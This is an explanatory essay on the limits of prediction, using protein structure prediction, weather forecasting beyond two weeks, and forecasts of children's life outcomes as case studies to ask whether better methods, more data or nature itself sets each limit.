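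One such area is proteins with few known relatives, including many from viruses and parasites. Newer models don't always have to look up relatives for each prediction, because they can learn patterns from sequences during training. ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026) released in May, builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. But a model can't learn from relatives that nobody has sequenced. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) tested how well AI models predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins. The latest Claude models did better on larger protein families, as specialized protein models do.

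Researchers can use general-purpose AI models to test how far reasoning gets without the databases. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well 12 of them could predict CASP16 structures by writing programs, without using specialized networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on a version of the GDT scale when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, the AI models came close to AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on proteins similar to a known structure. When a search found no similar structure, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3.

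Better models do get further without the databases. With only basic programming tools, GPT-5.6 scored an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26, and an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.38, according to HeadTopics' Japanese news summary, *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*. Unrelated shapes typically score about 0.17, and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. ESMFold2 reached 0.93. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. Ouyang attributes such abilities to memory in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*. Tu found no sign that the GPT models had trained on protein sequences at scale, which is some evidence against that explanation for these models, but OpenAI has not said what biological data it used.

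Proteins that move between several shapes are also hard to predict because there is little data for training a model or checking its answers. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive, and an archive entry usually shows a protein in one position. CASP's 2026 round included some proteins with a few well-measured shapes, and others for which laboratories have only blurrier measurements of many shapes at once. More computing could help if simulations became accurate enough to supply the missing data on how these proteins move.

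Predicting how proteins bind to other molecules has improved more. Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved greatly at CASP in 2022, mostly through methods built around AlphaFold 2. In 2026 a collaboration that included Google DeepMind added almost two million predicted complexes to the AlphaFold database, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports. Antibody binding is harder to predict. The body develops antibodies within weeks, so they share no long evolutionary history with the virus they attack, and correlated mutations give little information about where the two will touch. CASP called antibody binding a major failure area for the methods of 2024.

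Some of the recent progress on binding seems to come from better models. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap beyond AlphaFold* reports that the company's new system is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind in cases very unlike the training data. The improvement could come from better use of the same data or from a larger private collection of structures. In the 2026 round of CASP, a Chinese team ranked first for single proteins and for complexes involving antibodies. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a Xinhua news report, explains that the team gathered more evolutionary data, ran several prediction programs on a supercomputer and selected the best of their results. The ranking can't show how much of the team's lead came from the extra data and how much from the extra computing.

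### Data in place of search

Two resources are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. In protein prediction, data substituted for search. Related sequences and known structures made it unnecessary to examine more than a tiny fraction of Levinthal's 10⁴⁷ arrangements, though nobody found a fast way to search them all. A prediction that would have needed a trillion steps of simulation now takes minutes.

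But data and better methods each made the other more useful. The archive helped AlphaFold 2 far more than it helped the methods AlphaFold 2 beat, and AlphaFold 2 was far less useful for a protein with five known relatives than for one with a hundred. The network's own predictions could replace some laboratory structures in training, but only after it had learned from real ones.

The kind of limit biologists faced therefore changed over time. In 1980, the archive was tiny and few sequences were known, so even the designers of AlphaFold 2 would have had little to train it on. The limit was largely environmental. By 2018, most of the data were available, but biologists lacked a method that could use them. The limit was then cognitive by the better-planner test, although more computing power for the old methods would probably not have removed it.

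### Did AlphaFold solve an easier problem?

A critic could say that AlphaFold 2 never overcame the original limit, because calculating a protein's shape from its sequence and the laws of physics is as hard as it ever was. On this view, the program solves an easier problem, which is to guess the shape with the help of related sequences and known protein structures.

Folding on a grid is still NP-hard, and AlphaFold 2 doesn't show the steps a real protein goes through as it folds. Physical calculations also remain weak. When Zheng and colleagues used standard energy formulas to pick the better of two predictions by the same AI model, the formulas did barely better than chance.

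However, most biologists wanted the shape and cared about the physics mainly as a way to get it, so predicting the shape without simulating the physics solved their problem. AlphaFold 2 also does more than look up answers. It often predicted accurate shapes when no similar structure was known, and it places hydrogen bonds well although nobody gave it a formula for them. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs related sequences mainly to find roughly the right shape, and can refine the details without them.

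The objection is stronger when the easier problem gives a different answer from the original one. A newly designed protein may have no relatives, and a protein that moves has no single correct shape to look up. Designers can partly make up for this by testing many candidates. HeadTopics reports that when researchers made 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, 35 attached to their intended targets. Specialized models had helped choose the candidates, but researchers still needed laboratory tests to find out which ones worked.

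## Forecasting the weather beyond two weeks

By 2018, most of the data that AlphaFold 2 needed were already in public archives, and the shapes it had to predict were not changing. Weather forecasters start from incomplete measurements of moving air and have to finish before the weather arrives. Their forecasts have still improved steadily. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the useful range of the best forecasts at about ten days for large midlatitude weather systems, up from seven days thirty years earlier. A forecast usually counts as useful while the predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones.

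Since the 1960s, most meteorologists have believed that weather can't be forecast much more than two weeks ahead, and arguments about what a very capable AI could do sometimes cite this limit. But Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, produced forecasts of the weather of 2020 that kept some accuracy for 33 days, by using the later weather to choose each forecast's starting conditions.

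### Three sources of error

A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid that covers the globe. A model calculates how this starting state will change over the next few minutes or hours, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The forecast may fail because the starting state or the model is wrong. It may also fail because the atmosphere magnifies disturbances too small to measure, such as eddies inside a single cloud.

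Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and a founder of chaos theory, drew up a similar list in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (Lorenz, 1965). He noted that a thunderstorm could pass undetected between two weather stations and a hurricane could go unnoticed over the ocean. The models of the time also left out most of the effects of clouds and water vapor. He couldn't tell how much each problem contributed, because either could hide the benefit of fixing the other, but he was almost certain that improving both observations and models would help. The remaining possibility on his list was that the weather isn't deterministic, so that even complete knowledge of the present wouldn't settle the future, but he thought this mattered little compared with the other two.

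Errors in the model are cognitive by the better-planner test, because a better model can start from the same measurements. Errors in the starting state are harder to classify. Forecasters fill the gaps between measurements by combining them with an earlier forecast, a step called data assimilation. A better method of data assimilation improves the starting state without new instruments, but no method can recover a storm that left no trace in the measurements.

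### What halving the error buys

Small errors in a forecast grow roughly exponentially. If an error starts at *e*₀ and doubles every *d* days, after *t* days it is *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2023) quotes an example Lorenz gave in 1984, in which temperature measurements are off by 1 °C and the error doubles every four days. Most users would tolerate the resulting 4 °C error after eight days, but not the 32 °C error after twenty.

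If users will accept an error of at most 4 °C, this forecast is useful for eight days. With measurements accurate to 0.5 °C it would be useful for twelve days, and with 0.25 °C for sixteen. Each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one doubling time, here four days. In general the horizon is *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀), where *E* is the largest tolerable error. A 28-day forecast would require measurements accurate to about a thirtieth of a degree throughout the atmosphere. No real network of instruments comes close to that, but the formula puts no upper limit on the horizon.

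The two-week figure came from estimates of how fast small errors grow in models of the atmosphere. In the early 1960s, the organizers of the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an expensive international project, needed to show funders that longer forecasts were feasible. A committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney looked at three computer models. Small errors did not grow at all in one, doubled every ten days in another, and doubled every five days in the third. The committee relied on the third model and concluded in 1966 that the limit was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. The same reasoning with the ten-day model would have given about four weeks, because errors took twice as long to double.

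In later models, errors doubled faster, in about three days by 1970 and in little more than two by the early 1980s. Forecasts still became useful further ahead, because better observations and models reduced the initial errors. Lorenz said in 2007 that he had not expected forecasters to get as far as one week.

### Lorenz's stronger claim

Exponential error growth makes long forecasts difficult, and Lorenz argued that beyond some point they are impossible. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that in certain fluids, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Such a fluid obeys deterministic laws, but an observer whose measurements have any error can't distinguish it from a random one beyond that time.

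Greater detail can extend a weather forecast only so far, because errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a storm system takes about three days to double, an error in one of its clouds takes less, and an error in an eddy inside the cloud takes less still. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates the effect with a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the observations are perfect and the forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes confines the remaining errors to smaller motions, but if errors there grow twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds half of that, 1.75 days. An infinite number of halvings would give 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, and all the halvings after the first three would together add less than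 a day.

Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity to small changes that most people mean by the phrase. It creates an intrinsic predictability limit, a time after which forecasts fail unless the initial error is zero. Unlimited computing power would not remove this limit, because a forecaster would still need to know what every eddy was doing. By contrast, the time-bounded entropy of pseudorandom strings in cryptography falls for an observer with enough computing power to find the seed.

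The claim holds only if small motions carry enough of the energy. Zhang and colleagues give the condition in terms of the energy density at each wavenumber, the number of waves that fit into a given distance. This density must fall less than eightfold each time the wavelength halves. In the real atmosphere, it falls about eightfold for large weather systems but only about threefold for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometers, so the condition seems to hold at the small scales where the rapid growth begins.

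In Lorenz's model, the forecasting limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Shen and colleagues doubt that the model can be used to estimate these limits for the real atmosphere, because it leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms in the middle latitudes. When Lorenz changed how energy was spread across scales in the model in 1984, the limit for systems about 625 to 1,250 kilometers wide rose from one day to four. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion behave as Lorenz proposed.

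### How much room is left

Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit with a much more detailed model, the one the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used for its daily forecasts. They made ten forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in winter and three in summer. The ten starting states for each date differed by about as much as the uncertainty in real measurements. They then repeated the forecasts with differences a tenth as large.

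Even the smaller starting differences made a forecast useless within about two weeks. The main forecast for January 8, 2016, made fifteen days earlier, missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe. One of the runs with a tenth of the usual starting error also missed it, and predicted extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly warm. On average, forecasts with realistic starting errors were useful for about ten days, and those with a tenth of that error were useful for 13 to 15.

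The growth of the errors closely fitted a simple equation, dε/d*t* = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε), where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, the level at which two forecasts differ as much as two randomly chosen weather maps. The exponential growth rate is *a*, and the factor 1 − ε stops the growth at the maximum. The term *b* represents errors that spread to larger scales from small, fast-growing disturbances, and it matters most when ε is tiny. The table shows how long the error takes to reach half its maximum if *a* is 0.5 per day, an illustrative value. Because ε measures the energy of the error, cutting ε a hundredfold cuts the error in the wind tenfold.

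| Starting error ε | Horizon if *b* = 0 | Horizon if *b* = 0.001 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 days | 8.8 days |
| 0.01% | 18.4 days | 12.3 days |
| 0.0001% | 27.6 days | 12.4 days |
| Ever closer to zero | No limit | 12.4 days |

Without small disturbances, every tenfold improvement in the wind measurements adds nine days to the forecast. With them, the first improvement adds three and a half days and the second about two hours. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, estimating that cutting starting errors by 20% would gain a day, halving them two days, and cutting them to a tenth up to five days. Further cuts would gain almost nothing. Smaller weather systems reach their limit sooner, within three days for those less than 200 kilometers across.

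All these figures come from comparing runs of the same model, so they apply to the real atmosphere only if the model's errors grow as real ones do. Errors grew similarly over ten days in a second model with a finer grid, though Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of simulations with it.

### Month-long forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim compared the weather that occurred with forecasts from GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast was trained on 37 years of data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a weather model. GraphCast takes in two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, then uses its own output to predict the next one.

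With a neural network, it takes little computation to work out how a small change to any input would alter the final error. Vonich and Hakim started with an ordinary two-day forecast, compared it with the ERA5 data for those days, and calculated whether raising or lowering each number in the starting state would reduce the error. They changed all the numbers slightly in the better direction and repeated the process 100 times, a method called gradient descent. They then lengthened the forecast three days at a time, each time continuing from the adjusted starting state. A full adjustment took about four hours on one processor.

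They did this for midnight and noon of every day in 2020, 732 start times in all, using two weeks of later weather for each. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, they used 32 days of later weather and did the arithmetic with more digits, because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments. These forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts were at five. For the large-scale pressure pattern, which GraphCast predicts best, they stayed useful for 27.5 days and still showed statistically significant skill at 33.

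The adjustments were about as large as the errors in ordinary starting states. The temperature about a kilometer and a half above the ground, for example, typically changed by around a third of a degree. So for each date, there was a starting state that fit the measurements roughly as well as the usual one, and from which GraphCast's forecast could stay close to the real weather for about a month.

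No forecaster could have found those states at the time, because finding them requires knowing the weather being forecast. The experiment is similar to Howard's example of a clairvoyant who told a bidder the unknown costs, which set an upper limit on the value of any real survey. It shows how much GraphCast could gain from a perfect choice of starting state, but not whether today's observations contain enough information to make that choice. Vonich and Hakim say it is an open question whether such states can be found in real time.

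The adjustments had little room to write the later weather into the starting state, because a starting state holds only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to reproduce. The average adjustment also made physical sense. It strengthened the tropical circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other research suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

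### What happened in a second model

A starting state can also improve a forecast by compensating for a fault in the model. If a clock loses ten minutes a day, setting it ten minutes fast tonight will make it right tomorrow night, but the same setting would make an accurate clock wrong. To test how much this explained their results, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, from the 732 adjusted states.

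Pangu-Weather's error fell most at four days, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Much of GraphCast's gain therefore probably came from compensating for the model's own faults. An earlier study of a single heatwave by the same researchers had found similar gains in both models, but the gains differed in the larger sample.

The 21% is also an imprecise measure of how much the adjustments corrected errors in the starting state. Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two states that GraphCast uses and has no input for vertical wind. Vonich and Hakim also had to convert the data to a finer grid. These differences would have reduced the gain even if every adjustment had corrected a real error. But both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some of its faults, so part of the gain that carried over may reflect those faults rather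 than a more accurate starting state.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

Vonich and Hakim think their results are easiest to explain if large weather patterns are predictable for at least a month and small disturbances affect them only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some support for the second idea at shorter ranges. In simulations of two winter storms, they found that errors in large-scale features may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales.

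In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested whether AI models reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. They used six AI models and ICON, a conventional model that calculates the physics of air and water, to run five forecasts from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. The growth began in areas of rain and thunderstorms and spread to larger scales, as expected from theory.

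None of the AI models reproduced this process in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and a larger model called Aurora, the tiny differences grew no faster than ordinary forecast errors, which double in about a day. Each time Selz and Craig reduced the starting differences, these models' forecasts got longer, as in the first column of horizons in the table above. ICON's forecasts stopped getting longer at 12 to 13 days.

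Other AI models, including GraphCast, did show fast growth at first, but it came from rounding errors and other noise in the processors. The noise was spread evenly over the globe instead of being concentrated where it rained, and in two of the models it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different kind of processor. The same change moved GraphCast's apparent limit from about 15 days to about 17. Since that limit depends on the processor, it can't be a property of the atmosphere.

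Selz and Craig trace the failure to the training data. The reconstructed weather that these models learn from contains errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the test. Those errors hide the effects of such small disturbances, so a model can't learn them from the data. A network that learned the data perfectly would give nearly the same forecast for nearly identical starting states, so a bigger network of the same kind wouldn't help. The failure also does little harm to today's forecasts. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters by comparison. Selz and Craig estimate that it would dominate once those errors fell to about a tenth of their current size.

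Anyone using an AI model to find the ultimate limit of forecasting needs to know whether the model includes the process that is supposed to end predictability after two weeks. If GraphCast lacks that process, predictability beyond two weeks in GraphCast is weak evidence that the process is weak in nature.

Vonich and Hakim can reply that their forecasts matched real weather, which contains whatever butterfly effect there is. But using hindsight to adjust the starting state may have compensated for that effect. When errors double daily, a disturbance on day three has the same effect as one an eighth as large on day zero. Someone who knows how the weather turned out could therefore allow for an unforeseeable gust on day three by making a smaller change to the starting state. If the gust had not happened and the weather had taken another course, the same procedure might have found a different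 starting state to match. The month-long match would then show that GraphCast can follow either course, but not that anyone could have predicted which one the weather would take.

To help settle this, researchers could use a detailed physical model to simulate two months of weather that begin almost identically and then diverge, and see whether GraphCast can be made to follow both. If it can, its match with real weather would be weak evidence about the limit. Vonich and Hakim instead suggest trying their adjusted states in a conventional model. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question, and cite Vonich and Hakim for the opposite view. Neither side can check directly, because nobody can measure the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately than today.

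### Better models, better instruments and the atmosphere itself

Some of the old limit has proved cognitive. Forecasters gained three days in thirty years partly through better models and data assimilation, though faster computers and new satellites also contributed. Pangu-Weather is a clearer example because it slightly outperformed ECMWF's conventional model by learning from an archive of past weather, without any new measurements. The experiment with hindsight suggests that forecasts could improve further in the same way. Adding the average of the 732 adjustments to every starting state reduced GraphCast's error by 1% to 2%, and a forecaster could apply that kind of fixed correction without knowing the future.

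That is a small part of the 86%, however. The rest of each adjustment was specific to its date, and adjustments even a day or two apart had little in common, so forecasters can't rely on yesterday's correction to find today's. They would need more accurate measurements or a better way to interpret the ones they have. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere used to be clearly worse than those for the north because it has fewer weather stations, but the gap almost disappeared once satellites covered it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that smaller starting errors could still extend forecasts by three to five days in both hemispheres.

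The atmosphere may limit forecasts of a particular day's weather to about 15 days. Physical models give roughly that figure, and if they are right, no planner could extend it by thinking harder or measuring more accurately. If Vonich and Hakim are right about large-scale weather patterns, part of this supposed limit comes from inaccurate starting states, which better instruments or methods might improve. Nobody has yet issued a month-long forecast of that quality in advance.

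The limit applies to a single forecast of a given day's weather, and planners can often manage with less precise information. Slow changes such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, are predictable well beyond two weeks, according to ECMWF. Forecasters also run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and estimate the probability of a flood from the share in which one occurs. Palmer describes relief agencies that decide in advance how high this probability must be before they send food and medicine. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of losses in a flood, an agency should send them whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%, even though it can't know whether the flood will come.

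## Predicting how children's lives turn out

Better models have helped extend weather forecasts but have helped far less in predicting how children's lives turn out. In 2017, researchers ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's first nine years to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) that even the best predictions were poor, and only somewhat better than those of a formula with four variables.

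### The contest

The data came from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again as the child grew up. They also questioned teachers, gave vocabulary tests and noted the condition of the home, and they questioned the children at age nine. By 2020, social scientists had published more than 750 journal articles using the data.

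When the contest began, the study's staff had collected the answers from age 15 but not released them to outsiders. Salganik and colleagues chose six outcomes from that round. The two about the child were grade point average (GPA) and grit, a psychological measure of perseverance. The other four were eviction, material hardship in the household, layoff of the child's main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training.

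Each team received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and the six outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the other half. Teams could check their progress on some of these families through a public leaderboard, but the final scores came from a held-out group whose outcomes no team had seen. The held-out test was necessary because, with so many variables, a model can always find some combination that matches the grades of the children it learned from. Many such matches arise by chance and fail on new children.

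### The best scores

The organizers scored each set of predictions by R² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)². Here *yᵢ* is the true outcome for family *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction, *ȳ* is the average outcome among the training families, and the sums run over the held-out families. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting *ȳ* for every family scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best score for each outcome. R² uses squared errors, which makes the improvement look larger than it is in ordinary units. The last column therefore shows how much smaller the typical (root-mean-square) error was than the error from predicting the average for everyone.

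| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| GPA | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Job training | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Layoff | 0.03 | 1.5% |

For example, if guessing the average GPA for every child were typically off by 0.70 grade points, the best model's predictions would typically have been off by 0.63.

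The four-variable formula used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. It predicted outcomes better than many of the teams did. The winners for GPA, grit and layoffs combined three types of machine-learning model, according to *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019). Combining the teams' predictions brought little further improvement.

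The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and one full run took 959 hours of computing. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a one-variable formula was 0.01.

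Some outcomes were much easier to predict, but elaborate models were seldom the reason. Predictions of household income had an R² of 0.53, and a single variable did equally well. For the child's height, an elaborate model had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a formula that used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine to the formula, it also reached 0.62. So even when an outcome is fairly predictable, more analysis may add almost nothing, because one or two obvious facts already contain most of the useful information.

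### Two sources of error

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f̂*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f̂*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

*Y* is the outcome, *X* is the full set of measured variables, and *f̂*(*X*) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, how much outcomes vary among people with the same values on every measured variable. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people.

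Suppose a model's only input is whether a child changed schools before age nine. Among the children who did, half have a GPA of 2.0 at age 15 and half have 3.2, so the true average is 2.6. The model, trained on too few children, predicts 2.8 for all of them. Its average squared error is 0.40. Of this, (2.8 − 2.6)² = 0.04 is learning error, which better analysis could remove, and the remaining 0.36 is irreducible error.

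Now suppose an interviewer asks one more question, and the answers separate the children with 2.0 from those with 3.2. The "irreducible" 0.36 disappears. The term therefore describes a limit on prediction from a given set of variables, and other variables could still allow much better predictions. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) criticizes treating the two parts as fixed, since new data and methods keep removing error that once looked permanent.

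### What the families said

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the winning model predicted. The interviewer who led each conversation did not know the child's grades. These four children (the names are pseudonyms) illustrate what they found:

| Child | Predicted GPA | Actual GPA | What came out in the interviews |
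|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | After the last survey used for prediction, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | Attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor got her ready for school, and her grandparents and an aunt supported her and her mother |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Fought with her mother, who sometimes threw her out of the house |

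Nobody asked about the people who helped Lola. When Hennessey was nine, interviewers asked how close she felt to her mother, and she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. The data given to a model did not distinguish her from the other children who gave that answer, though her situation was probably much worse than most of theirs.

These explanations benefit from hindsight. The lead interviewers did not know the grades, but the families did, and people can usually find a reason for something that has already happened. Other children lose a father without their grades falling, so even a forecaster who knew about the death in advance would not have known to predict 1.50. Interviews with 40 families also can't show how much of the total error came from each source.

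### Which facts someone could have collected

A better investigator could have collected some of this information. Adding a fifth answer below "not very close" would have taken almost no effort, and interviewers could have asked who else helped to look after the child. The missing information was a cognitive limit for the survey's designers but an environmental one for the 160 teams, because they had to use the survey as it was.

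Knowing in advance which questions to add is much harder. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. One child had a wealthy mentor from another state, and another had a landlord who built a gym in the family's basement. A question about landlords and gyms might help with one child in thousands, so its value of information would be far too low to justify asking every family.

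Other facts existed but would have been too expensive or intrusive to collect. An investigator might have needed to spend days in Hennessey's home to see how bad things were. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, which few parents would describe to a survey interviewer. The contest's organizers also had genetic and geographic information but left it out to protect the families' privacy.

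The decisive facts about Bella and Charles probably did not exist when they were nine. A possible exception is the death of Bella's father. If he died of an illness that was already developing, a medical examination might have found signs of it, but if he died in an accident, there was nothing to find. Charles's term in the basement was still years away. No amount of thought about him at nine could have revealed it, although a forecaster could have allowed for the general chance of something like it.

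The amount of information missing for this reason depends on when the forecast is made. A survey at age 14 might have recorded the death of Bella's father and would have left less time for anything else to happen, but it would also have given a family or school less time to act on the forecast.

### Too few facts or too few families?

All the teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) takes this as evidence that some people are systematically hard to predict, an "intrinsic limitation" that a different algorithm can't overcome.

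The teams' shared errors show that switching between the methods of 2017 gained little, but they don't show that the 12,942 variables contained no more useful information. Most predictions were close to the average, so every team would make a large error for a child with a GPA of 1.25, whatever the reason for the low grades. Salganik and colleagues found that the hardest cases to predict were mostly those far from the average. The teams also learned from the same 2,121 families, so they may all have missed patterns that a larger sample would have revealed.

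The learning error may have been large. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and considers only their separate effects and the effects of pairs. The model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities. Data on more families would improve these estimates without changing the irreducible error. Asking more questions would lower the irreducible error but could raise the learning error, because the model would have more to estimate. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 81% of the squared error for GPA is learning error and how much is irreducible.

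### Births in the Netherlands

Records that cover a whole country can show whether having too few people in the data is the main problem. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, 987 of them available for training. The other used government registers of work, income, housing and family ties, with about four million people for training.

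The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect score is 1. The best survey model scored 0.76. It predicted 66% of the actual births, and 91% of the births it predicted happened. The best register model scored 0.59.

Part of this difference arose because births were more common in the survey group. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for that, the survey model scored 0.63, which suggests that data on about a thousand survey respondents were at least as useful as data on four million people in the registers. When they retrained the register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its score fell to 0.50. Most of the improvement from adding people came from the first 100,000.

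The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only these answers scored 0.64, and most of the submitted models did no better. A model based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25. That score may understate how well those facts predict births, because the simple models used a fixed 50% probability cutoff for predicting a birth, while several teams adjusted theirs. Even so, retraining two of the leading models without the question on intentions made them substantially worse.

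Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much luck in reproduction limits these forecasts. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determined who tried to have a child, and chance determined how soon they conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. The best possible score for the survey group was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The gap between 0.76 and that range could come from missing facts, imperfect methods or other chance events, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Some of the simulated luck may be predictable from genes or health records, which the teams did not have.

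### Language models and life histories

In the Dutch contest, one team trained a language model on register data turned into ordinary text. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) proposes combining all the records about a person into a single written biography, so that a model can use details that don't fit neatly into a table. The team's language model and a neural network trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57, while a more conventional method based on decision trees scored 0.59. These entries date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well language models from 2026 would do.

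*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a German study, found a larger benefit from a new method. The study trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on the histories of about 65,000 people, written as lists of events such as finishing school, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. In 35.3% of cases, the model correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it would happen, compared with 15.0% for the best other method.

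Most of the gain came from predicting timing more accurately. Judged on the type of event alone, the language model was correct in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for the best alternative. All the methods used the same life histories, so Liu and colleagues credit what the language model had learned about schools, jobs and illness from its original training on text. The other methods had failed to learn even some simple patterns, such as that the end of military service almost always follows its start. Predicting the next event is a different task from predicting a family's hardship six years ahead, but the result shows that better analysis can noticeably improve predictions for some questions about a life. Cantrell and colleagues say it is unknown how the newest methods would perform on the American data.

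### Choosing the questions and changing the outcome

Contestants in the Fragile Families Challenge could choose only how to analyze the data. Someone who can choose the survey questions may gain much more from careful thought, as the Dutch question about intentions shows. But a similarly predictive question may not exist for children's grades. Many adults decide whether to try for a baby and can tell an interviewer their decision, whereas a nine-year-old has no plan for a GPA at 15 and a parent rarely plans to lose a job. Experts had also thought hard about the American survey before the contest began, so the contest's poor results are some evidence about survey design as well as algorithms.

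A planner can also choose a more useful outcome to predict. Charles did badly in ninth grade but, by his own account, got As in every other year, so the prediction of 3.15 would have been closer to his average over several years. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for outcomes that combine several answers and 0.02 for other outcomes. The difference is small, but it would be expected if combining answers cancels out some of the chance variation.

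Even very inaccurate predictions can be useful for deciding whom to help. Suppose 20% of children will fail a year of school, and a model picks out a fifth of all children, of whom 35% will fail. The model's R² is only about 0.035, close to the best score for layoffs. But if a school used the model to fill 100 places in a tutoring program, it would reach 35 children who would otherwise fail, compared with 20 if it drew lots. A formula with a few variables would probably provide most of this benefit, so elaborate analysis would still add little.

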